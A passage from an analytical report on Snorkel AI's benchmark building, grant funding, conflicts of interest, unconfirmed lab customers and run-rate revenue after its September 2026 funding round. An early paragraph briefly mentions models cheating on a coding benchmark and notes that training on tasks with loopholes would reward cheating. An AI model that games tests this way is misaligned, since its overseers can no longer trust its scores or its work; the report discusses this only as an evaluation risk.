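Ratner credits Harvey's research team for Big Law Bench, the legal test mentioned earlier, with Snorkel AI's staff as collaborators. He also described a collaboration on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Newer versions have followed, and the leaders on version 4.1 now score 65.8%.

A hard test shows that models fail at something, but not that training on similar tasks would fix it. On GDPval+, for instance, Fable 5.1 passes 15.8% of tasks. A buyer can't tell from that figure alone whether the tasks are at a useful level of difficulty, or whether what a model learned from them would carry over to other work. The cheating on Senior SWE-Bench points to another risk. Staff can remove a task with a loophole from an evaluation score, but in training the same loophole would reward the model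 for cheating.

Snorkel AI also funds other people's tests. In February 2026 it committed $3 million to Open Benchmarks Grants, with support from Hugging Face, PyTorch and four other partners, and by July it had received hundreds of applications. Projects include Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* describes the $3 million as an estimated value. It is not a cash total, because awards can also take the form of expert data work or engineering help. In October Snorkel AI raised the commitment to $30 million and added a fellowship and funding for finding weaknesses in existing benchmarks.

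The company therefore helps define the tests used to judge models and also sells data for improving those models. Its home page lists "benchmark expansions" among its custom products. Ratner has publicly answered a different criticism, about "benchmaxxing", or training for the test at the expense of the subject. He told Chain of Thought that overuse of a tool does not diminish its value, and that public benchmarks need private and specialised tests alongside them. His answer addresses overfitting but not the company's conflict of interest.

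A similar conflict caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems made by the research group Epoch AI. Critics objected in January 2025 after learning that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

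Snorkel AI names its partners and works with universities, but its roles also overlap. In its July 2026 announcement, Snorkel AI quotes Fred Sala as a member of the grants' steering committee and a Wisconsin professor, but does not mention that he is also its chief scientist. One of the supported projects, SlopCode Bench, came from his university lab. None of this shows that he influenced that award, and the announcement does not explain how the committee handles applications from its members' own labs.

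## Customers, revenue and what press coverage established

Snorkel AI calls many of the companies it deals with partners. The word can cover at least five roles:

- A buyer pays Snorkel AI for datasets, environments or evaluation material.
- A technology partner works with Snorkel AI to serve other customers, for example by helping a bank build an agent on the partner's model.
- An investor owns shares in Snorkel AI.
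- A reseller sells Snorkel AI's products to its own customers.
- A research collaborator helps to write a paper or build a benchmark, perhaps without any money changing hands.

A lab pays for data only in the first role. One organisation can have several roles. The bank BNY, for example, uses Snorkel AI's software and owns shares in the company. Press coverage was already blurring these roles when Fortune (2021) named Apple, Intel and Stanford Medicine among Snorkel AI's "customers and partners" without separating the two.

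### Which labs buy the data

Ratner made his broadest claim in April 2026, when he told Chain of Thought that "we work with pretty much all the major frontier labs". He seems to have meant paid work, because he went on to describe what customers pay for. He also said the company produced data for most of the well-known coding agents. He named no lab, saying that customer work is private. He named one possible customer, Harvey, which is not a frontier lab.

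Labs have good reasons to keep these purchases secret, since a list of the data a lab buys would show competitors where its models are weak. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that Ratner is wrong, but it means outsiders cannot check his claims.

Snorkel AI's home page, *We build the data that pushes the frontier*, shows the logos of Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI under the words "Proud to partner with", without giving their roles. The logos are not simply a list of customers, since they also include Stanford, Brown, Washington and Wisconsin, and at least three of these universities have personal ties to the company. Its founders came from Stanford, Ratner is an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington, and its chief scientist is a professor at Wisconsin.

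The main evidence that Anthropic is a customer is a remark by Kate Jensen, its head of revenue, in Snorkel AI's release of May 2025. Jensen called for better evaluation and spoke of AI systems "aligned to enterprise needs". Jensen was responsible for selling Claude, and better evaluation tools would help businesses adopt it, so the remark fits a sales partnership at least as well as a purchase of training data. Snorkel AI also publicly tests Anthropic's models. In November 2026, Sobel reported that Fable 5.2 passed 71% of attempts at Snorkel AI's coding tasks, up from 53% for Fable 5.1. But anyone with access to a released model can test it, so these results are not evidence of a purchase either.

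OpenAI lists Snorkel AI in its partner directory. According to OpenAI's *Snorkel AI*, the company helps businesses and government agencies build specialised agents, "transforming OpenAI's frontier models into AI workflows" they can measure and trust. A bank or agency pays Snorkel AI, and OpenAI gains a user of its models. The page also mentions that Snorkel AI works with "leading AI labs", but not that OpenAI buys data from it. It lists AWS as a joint partner but does not describe its role.

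Microsoft's role is similar. Its article *How Snorkel AI helps enterprises build AI agents they can trust* describes Snorkel AI as one of the first AI companies invited into a Microsoft programme for start-ups. Many of Snorkel AI's customers run their systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In the article's main example, the customer was a global bank, and Microsoft supplied the computing. The bank's agent, which extracted information from legal contracts, was only about 25% accurate when experts tested it on real inquiries. After the team changed the grading criteria and training data, experts accepted 95% of its results.

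Deutscher reported that GV, the venture fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part in Snorkel AI's September 2026 funding round. That investment does not show whether Google's AI researchers buy data from Snorkel AI. For Mistral AI, the only public evidence is the logo.

None of these companies' statements confirms a purchase of training data, and coverage of the two latest funding rounds doesn't quote a lab confirming one. Snorkel AI's reported new revenue is better, though indirect, evidence that labs are buying, because so much of it would be hard to explain without some very large customers.

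### The September 2026 round

On 22 September 2026, Snorkel AI announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in a Series E round led by Insight Partners and S32. *Snorkel AI Raised $350 Million at a $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), an article on the investment news site HedgeCo Insights, lists the other investors. Addition, which had led the previous round, contributed significantly. New investors included March Capital and Third Point Ventures, and returning investors included Greylock, Lightspeed and Wells Fargo. The round brings Snorkel AI's total funding to about $587 million, including the $237 million it had raised by May 2025.

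Snorkel's new valuation of $3.5 billion is about 2.7 times the previous $1.3 billion, though headlines called it a tripling. 中财网 describes the $3.5 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the $350 million just invested. Without that cash, investors valued the business at $3.15 billion. If the earlier figure was also post-money, the existing shares became worth about 2.4 times as much as before.

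### What the growth figures measure

According to 張, Snorkel AI's annualised run rate passed $350 million in September 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Ratner wrote in a blog post the same week that the company had grown "over 18 times" and had just crossed $375 million. That growth is consistent with 張's figure for the previous year, since 375/20 is 18.75.

The figures also roughly match what Ratner said in April. On Chain of Thought, he expected growth of about tenfold over eight or nine months by the end of the quarter. Starting from $20 million, that would give a run rate of about $200 million at the end of June. Reaching $375 million by late September would then take growth of about 26% a month, close to the 29% a month implied by a tenfold rise in nine months. The match suggests that Ratner's statements are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them, because all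 the underlying figures come from him or his company.

A run rate annualizes revenue from a shorter period, so it can differ from what customers paid over the past year. The company could reach $375 million by multiplying one month's revenue of $31.25 million by 12, or one week's revenue of about $7.2 million by 52. Neither Ratner's quoted statement nor the reports specify which period he used. If the run rate rose from $20 million to $375 million over the year at a constant percentage rate, revenue for those 12 months would be (375 − 20)/ln(375/20), or about $121 million. If it rose by the same dollar amount each month, revenue would be about $198 million.

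Annualising also assumes that recent sales will repeat, which is fair for software subscriptions but weaker for datasets, since a lab may order one for a single model and not need it again. Ratner told Chain of Thought that companies selling simulated environments sell one product to ten labs, then "annualize the number" and raise money. He was criticising shallow products more than the arithmetic, but the same caution applies to Snorkel's own figure.

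The sources also don't make it entirely clear what the $20 million covers. 中财网 presents it as the company's annualised revenue, and Ratner's "we've grown" suggests the same. In April he used "top line", which normally means total revenue. But 張 also writes that the data service has grown more than 18 times since its launch. If that is right, the service now has a run rate above $360 million, leaving less than $15 million for everything else. The older software business could plausibly be that small, so both readings remain possible.

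The growth rate depends on which reading is correct. If the company also had $15 million of software revenue a year earlier, its total run rate rose from $35 million to $375 million, or about 11 times. The company-wide reading has more support, but Snorkel AI could settle the question by publishing its software and data revenue for both dates.

If the run-rate figures cover the whole company, investors valued Snorkel AI in May 2025 at about 65 times the run rate it had that autumn, and in September 2026 at a little over nine times its run rate. Investors often accept a high multiple when they expect fast growth, and Snorkel's run rate did grow fast. The lower multiple may also mean that they consider data sales less dependable or less profitable than software subscriptions, though none of them has said so publicly.

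### Revenue before and after paying experts

Snorkel AI's revenue is difficult to compare with that of marketplaces for expert labour, which may report either gross or net revenue. Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, while net revenue leaves out the money that goes to the experts. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends largely on whether the company controls the service before the customer receives it or arranges for someone else to provide it. Figures given to the press need not follow those rules.

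A hypothetical marketplace that bills labs $500 million a year and pays $350 million of it to experts has gross revenue of $500 million and net revenue of $150 million. Compared with Snorkel AI at $375 million, it looks a third larger by gross revenue but less than half the size by net revenue.

Neither comparison is fair, because Snorkel AI also has to pay experts out of its revenue. It sells a finished dataset at a set price, so its $375 million presumably includes their pay and the cost of the computing used to make the data. If those costs took half of that, the company would keep about $188 million, more than the marketplace that looks larger. If they took 70%, it would keep about $113 million, which is less. It is therefore more sensible to compare gross profit, the amount left after the direct costs of supplying customers. Ratner has told Reuters that margins are healthy, according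 to 張, but has not given a percentage.

### The profit forecast and the missing customer mix

張 and 中财网 both report that Snorkel AI expects to make a profit in 2026 while continuing to hire. 張 adds that the profit will depend on whether automation keeps production costs under control. It is unclear whether "profit" means net profit for the whole year or a positive result in its final months. The year is not over, and Snorkel AI, a private company, does not publish audited accounts.

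The mix of customers is just as uncertain. 張 lists frontier labs, large cloud operators, other businesses and the US federal government, and says coding data is among the most sought after. There is no breakdown by revenue. According to HedgeCo Insights, the company's announcement of the round gave no figures for revenue or for the share of it that comes from the largest customers.

That share could be very high. 張 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. Snorkel AI's run rate would be less than 40% of one such budget. One or two labs could therefore provide most of the revenue even if, as Ratner says, the company works with nearly all the major ones. If one of those customers moved the work in-house or chose another supplier, the run rate could fall as quickly as it rose.

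Customers in this market have switched suppliers before, and Snorkel AI may have benefited. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest data suppliers. 張 writes that the deal led other customers and investors to look for alternatives, and that Mercor and Surge AI also attracted capital. Labs might well hesitate to reveal their models' failures to a supplier that a competitor partly owns. But 張 does not name a customer that moved from Scale AI to Snorkel AI, so the deal is only a plausible reason for some of Snorkel AI's growth.

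### How coverage changed, and where its claims came from

In May 2025 the press presented Snorkel AI mainly as a supplier of tools to ordinary businesses. Snorkel AI's (2025) summary of a Forbes story, headed "Snorkel AI Raises $100 Million To Build Better Evaluators For AI Models", described the company's move from data labelling to leadership in AI evaluation. Crowdfund Insider's *Snorkel AI Raises $100M in Series D to Accelerate Enterprise AI Development* (2025) called it a provider of "AI data development tools". AIM Research questioned whether Snorkel AI's approach could compete with Labelbox and Scale AI, which sold their own complete platforms.

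By September 2026, coverage of Snorkel had shifted its focus to the AI labs. Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026) described the company as supplying the data and environments "behind advanced AI lab systems". The article's headline is almost identical to that of Snorkel's own release.

Both the business and the company's description of itself had changed in those 16 months. The May 2025 release was mostly about enterprises, but one sentence already mentioned work for leading developers of language models. Press coverage in both years largely followed the emphasis of the announcements, so it is better evidence of how Snorkel AI wanted to be seen than of when its customers changed.

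The September reports can also look like more confirmation than they are. HedgeCo Insights cites the company's release and "corroborating coverage" from TechCrunch, Reuters and SiliconANGLE, where Deutscher's article appeared. Yet the main business claims lead back to Snorkel AI:

| Claim | Apparent origin | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million raised at a $3.5 billion valuation | Company release | All the September reports |
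| Run rate up from about $20 million to over $350 million | The company, through Reuters | 張, 中财网 |
| Run rate of $375 million, growth of over 18 times | Ratner's blog post | Deutscher, 張 |
| Profit expected in 2026 | The company | 張, 中财网 |
| Meta–Scale AI deal sent customers to other suppliers | No source given | 張 |

The funding is the best-supported item, because Snorkel AI publicly named its investors and any of them could have objected. Insight Partners and S32 would also normally have examined the company's accounts before investing, but they have a financial interest in its success and have not published what they saw.

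Details can also change when one outlet repeats another's reporting. 張 presents the $3 million for open benchmarks as part of an expansion announced with the September round, but Snorkel AI had already committed that sum in February.

News since the funding round has added little about the business, and no newer revenue figure or confirmed purchase by a lab appears to have followed. The New York Stock Exchange mentioned the funding in a daily market update on 7 October (NYSE, *Snorkel AI Raises $350 Million to Help Push the Frontier*, 2026), which is not a sign that the company plans to list its shares. Snorkel AI's press page lists interviews with Ratner about the round and Vincent Chen about evaluation, both dated 8 October. The company's November posts cover model testing and training data.
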